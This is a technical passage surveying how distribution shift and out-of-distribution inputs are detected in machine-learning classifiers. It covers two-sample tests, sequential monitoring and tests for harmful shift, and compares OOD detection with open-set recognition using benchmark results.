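Under label shift, known classes change in frequency, but there may be no unusual inputs. Suppose 70 of 100 new digit images are sevens. If a detector's scores are distributed the same way for all ten digits, its AUROC for telling the new images from the old ones is 0.5. But 100 images from the old source would contain about ten sevens, with a standard deviation of three, so 70 sevens is twenty standard deviations too many.

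The clinic whose pneumonia predictor went from flagging 0.1% of patients to 5% is in the same position. Among 1,000 patients, that is 50 positive results instead of one.

Counting predictions can reveal a change in class frequencies even if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. If a share π of patients have pneumonia, it flags 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π of all patients, which changes whenever π does. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that, under label shift, the frequencies of the predicted classes change if and only if those of the true classes do, provided that every class occurred in training and the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often the classifier predicts each class for inputs of each true class. A predictor that flagged 30% of patients both with and without pneumonia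 would fail the invertibility condition, and it would flag 30% of all patients whatever the value of π.

In tests on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues detected label shift almost as well by comparing predicted labels as by comparing true labels, which an operator normally doesn't have.

### A two-sample test, step by step

Comparing predictions from before and after is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The operator first runs the classifier on a reference set of ID inputs that were not used in training and saves the outputs. The operator then runs the same classifier on the new inputs, measures the difference between the two sets of outputs, and calculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets had come from the same distribution. A p-value below a chosen level, often 5%, triggers an alarm.

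The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the difference between two sets of scores as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. In the invented digit-reader scores, the five digits are the reference set and the five letters are the new data. One of the five digits and four of the five letters score 0.81 or lower, so the gap at 0.81 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No other score gives a larger gap.

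If digits and letters had the same distribution of scores, all 252 ways of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. Of these, 90 give a gap of at least 0.6, so the p-value is 90/252, or about 0.36. Five inputs per group are too few for an alarm, even though the AUROC for these scores is 0.80. With 50 inputs per group and the same gap, the p-value would be about one in 100 million.

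A digit classifier has ten outputs, one for each class. To compare two datasets, we can run a KS test on each output and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so an alarm requires at least one p-value below 0.5%. Alternatively, we can test all ten outputs together using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity between inputs in the same set with the average similarity between inputs in different sets. The two averages should be about equal if both sets come from the same distribution.

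### *Failing Loudly* and what came after it

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran an early comparison of such tests that monitoring papers still cited in 2026. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images in ten ways, usually changing 10%, 50% or 100% of them, and ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 images. They applied KS and MMD tests to raw pixels, several compressed versions of the images and a classifier's outputs. They also trained a domain classifier, a network that learns to tell old images from new ones. If it beats guessing on images it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ.

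The best method overall was also one of the simplest. It applied a KS test to each of the classifier's ten softmax probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction. Averaged over all the shifts, it detected 19% of them from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 3%, 36%, 54% and 72%. Detection rates differed greatly between kinds of shift, as these results for the best method show.

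| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only one class left, some images also distorted | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| moderate rotation, displacement and zoom | 30% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| strong noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| some or all images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| faint noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

Removing a class is a label shift, and the KS test is poorly suited to detecting it. If all the zeros disappear, the cumulative distribution of the "zero" output shifts by only about 0.1, because zeros were a tenth of the data. After the Bonferroni correction, the shift must reach about 0.17 to raise an alarm with 100 images, but only about 0.08 with 500. Counting predicted zeros would be more sensitive, since the chance of finding none among 100 ordinary images is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about three in 100,000.

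The method also did badly when the shift affected few images. With 10% of the images altered, it detected 25% of shifts when given 100 images and 54% when given 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection may suit such cases better. They also state that their framework cannot classify a single image as in or out of distribution, though the domain classifier can pick out the images it most confidently assigns to the new set.

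The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's unaltered training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, and on average the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right. A KS test on the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference was too small to look significant to the eye, and it did not hurt the classifier.

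Later methods need fewer inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced the Detectron, which trains extra classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it on the new inputs. This is difficult if the new inputs resemble the training data, because what a classifier learns from the training data also applies to them. If the classifiers can easily disagree with the model, the training data provide little information about how to label the new inputs. The Detectron outperformed earlier tests on images and tabular data, particularly with as few as ten new examples.

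*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 existing detection scores. It converts each score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of reference images, then pools the p-values with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over the detectors. Because detectors tend to agree, it also corrects for their overlap. For an ImageNet classifier shown photographs of new classes, the combined score had an AUROC of 93.0% on single images. A KS test on windows of three images raised this to 95.7%, and windows of eight separated new classes from old ones perfectly. Those windows contained only new classes, which is the easiest case for a window test.

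Testing a group of images together can detect a shift that single-image detectors mostly miss. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another that contained the same classes. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six single-image detectors separated the two collections poorly, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 and FPR95 between 83% and 88%. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the windows grew, and one test was reliable even with 16. Larger windows delay detection, since a drone that takes one photograph a second needs about a minute to collect 64.

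A test on a model's outputs misses any change that leaves the distribution of outputs the same. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two numbers. In training, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. Every input is now unlike those in training, but the sums are distributed exactly as before. Mougan and colleagues therefore compare how much each number contributed to each prediction, and these contributions change.

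### Groups and small batches

The bank from the card example has to judge groups of payments, each much smaller than a month's data. Suppose one in 50 of a customer's payments exceeds £300. A single payment of that size is unremarkable, but if payments were independent, the probability of eight in a row would be (1/50)⁸, or about three in 100 trillion. Payments aren't independent, though, because someone furnishing a flat makes many large purchases in the same week. A detector for group anomalies therefore has to learn what ordinary groups look like, including shopping sprees, and someone has to decide whether a group means one card, one hour or one shop. Yang and colleagues note that group anomalies are common in data mining.

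*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for small batches of images. The test uses generative models, which assign a probability density to every possible image. One such model, Glow, was trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. It gives images of house numbers a higher density than its own training images, although one would expect strange images to get a low density.

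Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that this happens because the densest region of a distribution can contain almost no samples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each followed a standard normal distribution, the most probable image would be the mean, yet nearly all samples would lie about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations away from it. The region where nearly all samples fall is called the typical set.

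For a batch of M images, their test computes

|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H|,

where p(xₘ) is the density of the m-th image and H is the model's entropy, which they estimate as the average of −log p over the training images. They flag the batch if the result exceeds a threshold ε. To choose ε, they draw many random batches of size M from held-out normal images and see how large the difference gets.

Averaging −log p over a batch can detect the narrow process from the earlier example, whose numbers had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The expected average is about 1.42 for normal data and about 0.92 for the narrow process. For a single number, a difference of 0.50 means little, because −log p has a standard deviation of 0.71. Over a batch of 25, the standard error is 0.14, so the difference is three and a half standard errors.

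With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and wrongly flagged 1% of normal batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 classes. With Glow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average density closer to the expected value than held-out faces did. Larger batches cannot help in that case, because the test compares only the averages.

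### Alarms during deployment

An operator who monitors a system for months tests it repeatedly. Thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes (1 − 0.95³⁰). *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out that naively applying the usual corrections for repeated testing makes the tests too conservative. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence as inputs arrive.

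One way to build such a test is as a betting game. In the pen example, the monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by exp(0.5x − 0.125) after each image of thickness x. This factor is the density of x under the new pens divided by that under the old ones. If the pens have not changed, the factor averages exactly 1, so the game is fair, and an alarm set to go off when the capital reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so, however long the monitor runs. If the new pens are in use from the start, the logarithm of the capital grows by 0.125 per image on average, and since ln 20 is about 3, the alarm comes after roughly 24 images.

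This simple version is slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. The logarithm falls by 0.125 per image on average while the old pens are in use, so after 1,000 such images it would take about another 1,000 from the new pens just to bring it back to its starting value. A CUSUM chart, a tool from industrial quality control, solves this by resetting the running total to zero whenever it turns negative. The chart reacts quickly to a late change but lacks the lifetime guarantee, because an endless stream will eventually produce a false alarm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on monitoring clinical AI, describes medical uses of these charts. It also describes CheXstray, a monitor that combines scan metadata, predicted probabilities and image features over sliding time windows into one measure of drift.

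The betting game above requires knowing what the new pens will do. Conformal test martingales drop this requirement by ranking each new score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the monitor bets that the ranks are not equally likely. *WATCH* (2025) adds weights so that the monitor adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm for severe ones.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies sequential monitoring to classifiers that estimate how likely a text is to be unsafe. Its main detector runs KS tests against a reference set of 100 or 200 scores, which stays fixed once monitoring begins. If the reference kept updating, a slow drift could become part of it and never trigger an alarm.

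### Does the shift do any harm?

Hospital data change constantly, and *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* lists clinical protocols, seasons and recording errors among the causes. With enough data, a two-sample test will detect even trivial changes, as it did with MNIST's sixes. Rabanser and colleagues also divided photographs of objects by viewing angle, and their tests detected a shift that did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

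*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows with chest X-ray classifiers that a shift can be detectable without being harmful. The last layer of each network computes its outputs, called logits, as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of 1,024 numbers describing the image. Adding a vector δ to h leaves z unchanged if Wδ = 0, just as a layer that sums two numbers gives 5 for both (2, 3) and (3, 2). The researchers altered h in this way in six trials, and the logits stayed the same to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on a compressed version of h detected a shift in every trial, while the same test on five of the logits detected none.

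They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur. Tests on h raised an alarm in 97% of cases and tests on the logits in 52%. To find out which signals predict harm, they first measured harm as the increase in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The change in average predicted probabilities was the best predictor of this increase. Its typical error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average harm seen in other conditions. But when they measured harm as a drop in the classifier's AUC, which reflects how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, the same signal's error was 63% larger than the baseline's. Anyone building a test for harmful shift therefore has to specify which kind of harm it should detect.

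The shifts were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the quality standard Badea and colleagues had set in advance. The invisible alterations had the same effect on two other networks that passed a separate check.

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly by tracking a chosen measure of the model's risk, such as its error rate. Their method raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the risk has risen by more than the operator tolerates. If the usual error rate is 5% and the tolerance is two percentage points, the alarm requires evidence of an error rate above 7%. The method depends on learning the correct answers, and in medicine a confirmed diagnosis may come late or never.

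In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) use a second model to estimate the error of each prediction without the correct answers. Their method raises an alarm when the share of predictions with estimated error above a chosen threshold rises significantly. This works only if the second model estimates error well enough. Badea and colleagues built a simplified version whose second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error, and they caution that its weak results are not evidence against the original method.

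*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a few true labels with many predicted ones. Suppose the error rate estimated from predicted labels is 8% over 10,000 inputs. For 200 of those inputs, the true labels are also known, and the estimated error rate is 7% with the predicted labels but 10% with the true ones. Adding the three-point difference corrects the overall estimate to 11%.

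Even a correct estimate of harm doesn't identify its cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. If patients' recorded ages suddenly fall, the clinic may have younger patients, or a program may be entering missing ages as zero. Leest and colleagues reproduce each kind of change on older data with known labels, then estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it.

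Some harmful changes don't affect the inputs. If the post office rules that sevens without a crossbar count as ones, people may go on writing exactly as before, and then neither a single-input detector nor a two-sample test on unlabelled images can detect the change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore treats this kind of change, called concept shift, separately from changes in the inputs and uses a separate hypothesis test for it.

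### Why most taxonomies stop at the single input

People usually use OOD detectors to decide whether to trust a classifier's answer to a single input, so researchers label each test input as known or unknown and compute measures such as AUROC. A two-sample test gives one result for a whole dataset, so evaluating it requires many datasets, some shifted and some not.

Yang and colleagues' definitions exclude label shift, the clearest case in which a dataset changes but no single input is unusual. This exclusion also makes it easier to treat the single input as the only unit worth judging.

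The two problems also have separate literatures. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes two-sample tests as methods for detecting covariate shift and uses "OOD detection" only for deciding whether an individual sample came from the training distribution. Rabanser and colleagues link the two, noting that their problem reduces to anomaly detection when there is only one new example.

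The taxonomy separates inductive from transductive tasks by when the data arrive, not by whether a single input or a whole dataset is judged. An outlier detector receives a whole collection but classifies each member separately. If someone delivers 100 images of eights to a system built for threes, an outlier detector given only this batch has no basis for flagging any of them, because each one looks like the rest.

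## Are the differences between the traditions real or only habits of benchmarking?

The taxonomy's four questions have the same answers for open-set recognition and OOD detection, so any real difference between the two fields must be in something else. Yang and colleagues name three candidates: the fields build benchmarks differently, open-set researchers avoid extra training data, and OOD detection covers more kinds of tasks and methods.

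### One dataset or several

Yang and colleagues treat the first difference as a matter of tradition, because splitting one dataset by class and borrowing unknown inputs from other datasets both test whether a detector notices new classes. They are right about the definitions, but a detector can use different clues in each test. When a network trained on six classes of CIFAR-10 is tested on the other four, the new images have much the same textures and colours as the old ones. If it is instead trained on all ten classes and tested on house numbers, almost everything about the images is new.

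Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, examined a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation in each of its four blocks of layers. In the early blocks, which respond to edges and textures, images from the six held-out classes produced activations similar to those for familiar images. Only the later blocks differed. Images of house numbers produced activations very different from those for familiar images in the early blocks, but more similar in the later ones. A detector that uses only the last layer therefore misses the early differences that make house numbers easy to spot.

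Open-set researchers sometimes take known and unknown classes from different datasets. In their CIFAR+10 test, a classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the unknown classes come from CIFAR-100 and might include bicycle, bee, porcupine and baby. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) object in *Open-Set Recognition* that nobody can tell whether a detector in this test is reacting to a new kind of object or to low-level differences between the two datasets' images.

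The Semantic Shift Benchmark includes a collection of 200 bird species described by 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. A classifier learns 100 of the species, and the attributes show how closely each remaining species resembles a known one. In the paper that proposed the benchmark, the main detector had an AUROC of 88.3% on the less similar species and 79.3% on the more similar ones.

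Similarity turned out to matter much more than the number of unknown classes, which is what the older measure of difficulty counts. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, define the "openness" of a problem as

1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are the ones the system must identify. For a classifier with 1,000 known classes, adding 1,000 unknown classes to the test gives an openness of 18%, and adding 10,000 gives 59%. Vaze and colleagues found that going from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points. Keeping the number at 1,000 but choosing classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by five to six points.

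The difference in benchmarking is a habit, because either field could adopt the other's tests without changing its definition. But a high score on one kind of test is weak evidence of a high score on the other unless the new classes in both are about equally hard to distinguish from the old ones.

### Open space risk

The second difference, avoiding extra training data, has a theoretical origin. Scheirer and colleagues start from the support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form separates two classes with a flat boundary. The boundary is placed to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. If it separates dogs from birds and frogs, the classifier labels everything on the dog side "dog", including a raccoon far from every dog in the training data.

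They call the region far from known examples open space. Open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts the point x as a member of the class and 0 otherwise, O is the open space, and S_o is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class.

With two features, the ball is a disc. Suppose it has a radius of 10, all the training dogs lie in a smaller disc of radius 1 at its centre, and the boundary passes through the centre. The classifier accepts half of the large disc, and the only part of that half near any training data is half of the small disc. That part is 1²/10², or 1/100, of the accepted area, so the open space risk is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99.

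Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as finding the classifier that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the empirical risk, meaning the error on the training data, and λ sets how much that error counts. The training data may include examples of other known classes, so the definition does not forbid outside examples. However, they enter only through R_E. If we add more frogs, the boundary may turn, but the classifier still accepts half of the disc and the open space risk is still 0.99. A turn of five degrees moves the boundary by just 0.09 at a distance of 1 from the centre, but by 0.87 at a distance of 10, where there are no examples to show whether the move was right. Outside examples would have to surround the dogs on every side to close off the region, and nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't a dog.

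Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. A slab of width 1 near the centre covers about 6% of a disc of radius 10 and 0.6% of a disc of radius 100. Scheirer and colleagues take the slab's risk to be zero because this share goes to zero as the disc grows. But the share is a fraction of the whole disc's area, whereas their formula divides by the accepted area. Under the formula, the slab's risk is also high, because the slab extends indefinitely in two directions. When the larger disc has radius 10, more than 90% of the slab's area within it already lies outside the small disc. They do say that their formula is only one possible definition.

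Yang and colleagues write that open-set researchers discourage extra data because they want a guaranteed bound on this risk. This rules out outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure on a collected set of OOD examples. A simpler reason to discourage extra data is that, in the definition by Scheirer and colleagues, unknown classes appear only in testing. If a collected set of outside images contains the test classes, the test no longer measures how the system handles unknown classes. The rule against extra data restricts which methods may compete without changing the task, so results with and without outside data are not comparable.

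### Is OOD detection broader?

Yang and colleagues give multi-label classification, where one photograph can have several correct labels, as an example of OOD detection being broader than open-set recognition. This difference reflects what researchers have published more than what the problem allows. Scheirer and colleagues formulate open-set recognition for a single class of interest and apply it to face verification, where the system must accept one person and reject everyone else. One could apply the same formulation separately to each label of a photograph.

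The methods also overlap. Yang and colleagues list density models among the approaches to OOD detection, but open-set recognition uses them too. OpenHybrid, which Vaze and colleagues describe as one of the strongest open-set methods of its time, fits a density model to the features that a classifier computes.

### Do methods carry over?

If the two fields address the same problem, a method that works in one should work in the other. Vaze and colleagues first examined how open-set performance depends on the classifier itself by training three open-set methods on standard benchmarks. The classifiers' accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with their AUROC for separating known from unknown classes. Among a wide range of networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones.

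This suggested that simply training the ordinary classifier better would improve detection. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the softmax baseline on TinyImageNet, a hard benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, but that classifier had made only 30 passes through its training data. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600 passes, used better data augmentation and other standard techniques, and changed the detection score, which together raised the AUROC to 83.0%. When they gave ARPL + CS, a leading open-set method, the same kind of training, its average AUROC across six benchmarks was within 0.03 points of the improved baseline's. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better classification.

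Their new score was the largest logit instead of the largest softmax probability. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (8, 5, 5) and (3, 0, 0) both give a top probability of 91%, even though the largest logit is 8 in the first case and 3 in the second. Using the largest logit helps because networks tend to compute features of smaller magnitude for unfamiliar images, and the softmax discards much of that information.

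A detector that accepts inputs whose largest logit is high does not bound open space risk. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so multiplying all the features of a familiar image by ten makes its largest logit about ten times as large. The detector therefore accepts points arbitrarily far from any training example. So open-set researchers can follow the rule against outside data and still use a method that lacks the guarantee that motivated the rule.

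Vaze and colleagues also tested the largest logit on OOD benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other datasets as unknown, its AUROC averaged 95.1%, compared with 90.9% for the softmax baseline and 94.1% for the best of the other OOD methods in the comparison. With CIFAR-100 as known, it scored 80.8%, below the 84.1% of a distance-based method. They used especially well-trained networks and took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so some of the gains may come from the networks.

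For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the largest logit was worse at detecting pure noise (AUROC 73.5%) than photographs from CIFAR-10 (77.7%), which are much more similar to the training data. Outlier exposure did better on noise (95.7%) than on CIFAR-10 (75.7%). Vaze and colleagues take the largest logit's unexpected result as evidence that the two fields' questions may have different and possibly unrelated solutions.

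In a more controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in three ways: ordinary training, ARPL + CS from the open-set literature, and outlier exposure from the OOD literature. ARPL + CS learns points that represent what each class is not, and generates confusing examples to stand in for unknown classes. They applied various detection scores to each network, using six outside datasets and four open-set benchmarks, and averaged the results over five runs. One score, energy, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, signed here so that higher means more familiar. For the logits (8, 5, 5), it is 8.1, close to the largest logit. The table shows average AUROCs.

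| Training | Detection score | OOD benchmarks | Open-set benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | largest softmax probability | 93% | 89% |
| ordinary | largest logit | 94% | 90% |
| ordinary | energy | 95% | 90% |
| ordinary | SEM | 74% | 42% |
| ARPL + CS | largest logit | 95% | 92% |
| outlier exposure | largest logit | 99% | 94% |

Most of these methods work on both kinds of benchmark. The largest logit and ARPL + CS came from open-set recognition and do well on OOD benchmarks, while energy and outlier exposure came from OOD detection and do well on open-set benchmarks. SEM, another score from OOD detection, is an exception. It separates other datasets from CIFAR-10 moderately well but does worse than guessing on the three of four open-set benchmarks on which Wang and colleagues ran it.

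Outlier exposure transfers less well than one would expect from its average results. On TinyImageNet, it lowered the AUROC of the largest logit from 81.3% to 80.2%. In larger tests with a ResNet-50, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 88.3% on less similar bird species. Outlier exposure lowered this to 79.2% when the outside examples were photographs of places, and to 75.2% when they came from YFCC15M, a general photo collection. The photographs of places helped slightly on new ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues attribute the method's earlier success in small tests to the 300,000 random outside images, which resembled the test images. These results support the open-set researchers' caution about outside data.

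Both sets of experiments concern image classification, and Vaze and Han worked on both, so the experiments are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues suggest assigning new classes to open-set recognition and new conditions to OOD detection. That would make the two fields clearly different, but it conflicts with Yang and colleagues' account, in which most OOD researchers also look for new classes.

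### When the model already knows the unknown class

Both fields originally defined the unknown as whatever was missing from training. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection, undermines this definition. Vaze and colleagues found that a network called a vision transformer detected unknown classes better than its accuracy predicted, but it had seen some of those classes during pretraining. To avoid this problem in their bird experiments, they pretrained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

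Such a precaution is impractical with CLIP, a vision-language model trained on a very large scale. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP converts the photograph and each prompt into vectors, computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each prompt, multiplies these values by 100 and applies the softmax.

Suppose the user lists only "cat" and "dog", and the photograph shows a fox. If the similarities are 0.22 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog" (invented numbers), the logits are 22 and 24, and "dog" gets a probability of 88%. If the user then adds "fox", which has a similarity of 0.31 and so a logit of 31, "fox" gets 99.9% and "dog" falls to about 0.1%. The photograph was OOD at first only because "fox" was not on the list. CLIP could already recognise foxes, so adding the word made the photograph ID without further training.

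For CLIP, Miyai and colleagues adopt the definition that an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. They argue that the older definitions no longer work, because whether an image is OOD does not depend on CLIP's pretraining data or its ability to generalise. For a classifier trained from scratch, the old and new definitions agree, because the classes it can output are the classes it was trained on.

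A class can also be on the list when the model knows little about it. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) note that CLIP's accuracy drops considerably on satellite images and close-ups of textures. A satellite photograph of a listed type of land is ID by the new definition, yet CLIP may misclassify it. CLIP was also very poor at rejecting unlisted textures similar to the listed ones, while a small classifier trained on textures did much better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore average the probabilities from three classifiers: CLIP with text prompts, a classifier trained on CLIP's image features, and an ordinary classifier trained on the user's own images.

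An ID verdict from CLIP thus provides less information than one from a classifier trained from scratch, because it means only that the class is on the user's list, not that the class appeared in training.

### Which fields have merged?

Miyai and colleagues revise the unified taxonomy based on this change. In the first version of their survey, from July 2024, they counted papers that applied vision-language models to images and appeared at leading venues up to June 2024.

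| Task | Papers |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | 13 |
| Sensory anomaly detection, mostly industrial | 6 |
| Semantic anomaly or novelty detection | 2 |
| Outlier detection | 1 |
| Open-set recognition | 0 |

Miyai and colleagues conclude that OOD detection has absorbed open-set recognition. Their better evidence is that researchers now split ImageNet into known and unknown classes, as open-set researchers did, and call the task "hard OOD detection". One such set of splits, ImageNet-protocol, was originally created for open-set recognition.

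The count of zero is weaker evidence, because it depends on what researchers call their work and leaves out papers that don't use vision-language models. The term "open-set" still appears in the titles of Miller and colleagues' 2024 study of vision-language models and *GHOST* (2025), short for "Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique", which cites methods from both fields. However, the term may no longer identify a separate problem.

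Miyai and colleagues revised the survey in June 2025, and it appeared in a journal that year. Individual papers published since the count continue the trend. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use the harder ImageNet split from Vaze and colleagues' open-set benchmark as near-OOD data. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* introduces a test with harder new classes because detectors had almost reached the maximum scores on conventional tests. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that methods that work without ID training images commonly represent each class by the text of its name, but argues that this text matches the images poorly. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025) extend OOD detection to large vision-language models in *Reflexive Guidance*.

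Semantic anomaly detection declined for a different reason. CLIP-based methods had already reached about 99% on the usual benchmarks with one known class, leaving little to improve. When there are several known classes, the task treats them all as one "normal" group and so makes poor use of CLIP's ability to tell classes apart. Miyai and colleagues add that harder datasets could revive the field.

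### Labels, clean data and defects

A real difference remains between systems that must classify ID inputs and systems that only accept or reject them. AUROC ignores wrong labels, but the open-set classification rate (OSCR) counts a known input only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly. OSCR then compares the share of known inputs that meet this standard with the share of unknown inputs the system accepts. In one of Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet tests, replacing the softmax probability with the largest logit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered OSCR from 51.4% to 50.7%. These changes are small, but they show that which detection score is better can depend on whether the labels matter.

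Whether the training data is clean also still matters, though less often. Miyai and colleagues argue that outlier detection has declined because users can adapt CLIP with a few labelled images, so they rarely need a large and possibly contaminated collection. Contamination is still a problem when the images have no labels. In unsupervised universal fine-tuning, a task introduced in 2024, the system adapts CLIP to a list of classes using unlabelled images, some of which belong to none of those classes.

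The clearest remaining difference is between detecting new kinds of objects and detecting defects. A scratched screw is still a screw, so checking only whether an object belongs to a class on the user's list gives no reason to reject it. Miyai and colleagues point out that what a model has learned doesn't affect whether a part is defective, which is why the definition of industrial anomaly detection did not change after CLIP was introduced.

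Finding defects also requires different methods. CLIP learned mainly to recognise what an image shows, whereas a defect is a condition of an object and often occupies a small part of the image. WinCLIP, an early method, compares small windows of the image with many descriptions of normal and damaged objects. Several later methods train on defects from one industrial dataset, such as MVTec-AD, and are then applied to another, such as VisA. Industrial systems usually also have to show where the defect is, which CLIP-based OOD detection does not.

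A single method can still look for both industrial defects and objects of new classes, as InCTRL (2024) does. The user defines what is normal by providing a few normal images instead of listing names.

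## Can a detector tell a new class from a new condition?

A detector that finds both damaged parts and unfamiliar objects may raise the same alarm for either. The difference matters when a classifier should keep working in new lighting but decline objects it has no label for. Most tests cannot show whether a detector makes this distinction, because their unfamiliar images differ from the training images in both class and appearance.

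Suppose the digit reader learned from white digits on a black background and is tested on rejecting colour photographs of beaches. The rule "reject anything in colour" gets a perfect AUROC without using any information about digits. The same rule fails when only the class or only the appearance changes. It accepts a white letter on black and rejects a colour photograph of a house number.

Ahmed and Courville argued in 2020 that low-level image statistics are enough to tell CIFAR-10 from noise, scenes or house numbers. Testing on another collection of object photographs doesn't remove the problem, because every dataset has quirks from how people collected and selected its images. They therefore recommended training on all but one class of a dataset, testing on the missing class, and repeating this for every class, so that known and new images come from the same collection. For a harder test,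 they assembled groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider.

Some popular tests don't contain mostly new classes. *ClusterMine* cites an estimate that the Places benchmark, a collection of scene photographs, has a semantic overlap of almost 60% with ImageNet. A detector that separates the two collections almost perfectly must rely partly on something other than class.

### Adding familiar digits that look unfamiliar

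Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the borrowed datasets but changed which images count as familiar. In their tests, a good detector should accept both ordinary and covariate-shifted ID images and reject near-OOD and far-OOD images.

In the digit test, a small network called LeNet-5 was trained on MNIST. The covariate-shifted ID images were house numbers from SVHN and scanned digits from USPS. The near-OOD images were letters from notMNIST and clothing from FashionMNIST, both similar in style to MNIST. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs with and without the covariate-shifted digits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The last two rows are explained below.

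| Detection score | Only MNIST digits are ID | All digits are ID |
|---|---|---|
| largest softmax probability | 96.06% | 36.12% |
| energy | 99.49% | 31.56% |
| Mahalanobis | 95.85% | 69.76% |
| low-level statistics alone | 99.78% | 70.27% |
| SEM | 93.85% | 88.47% |

The first column uses the paper's own averages, which do not quite match its separate results for letters and clothing. Those results average 99.8% for energy and 97.3% for SEM.

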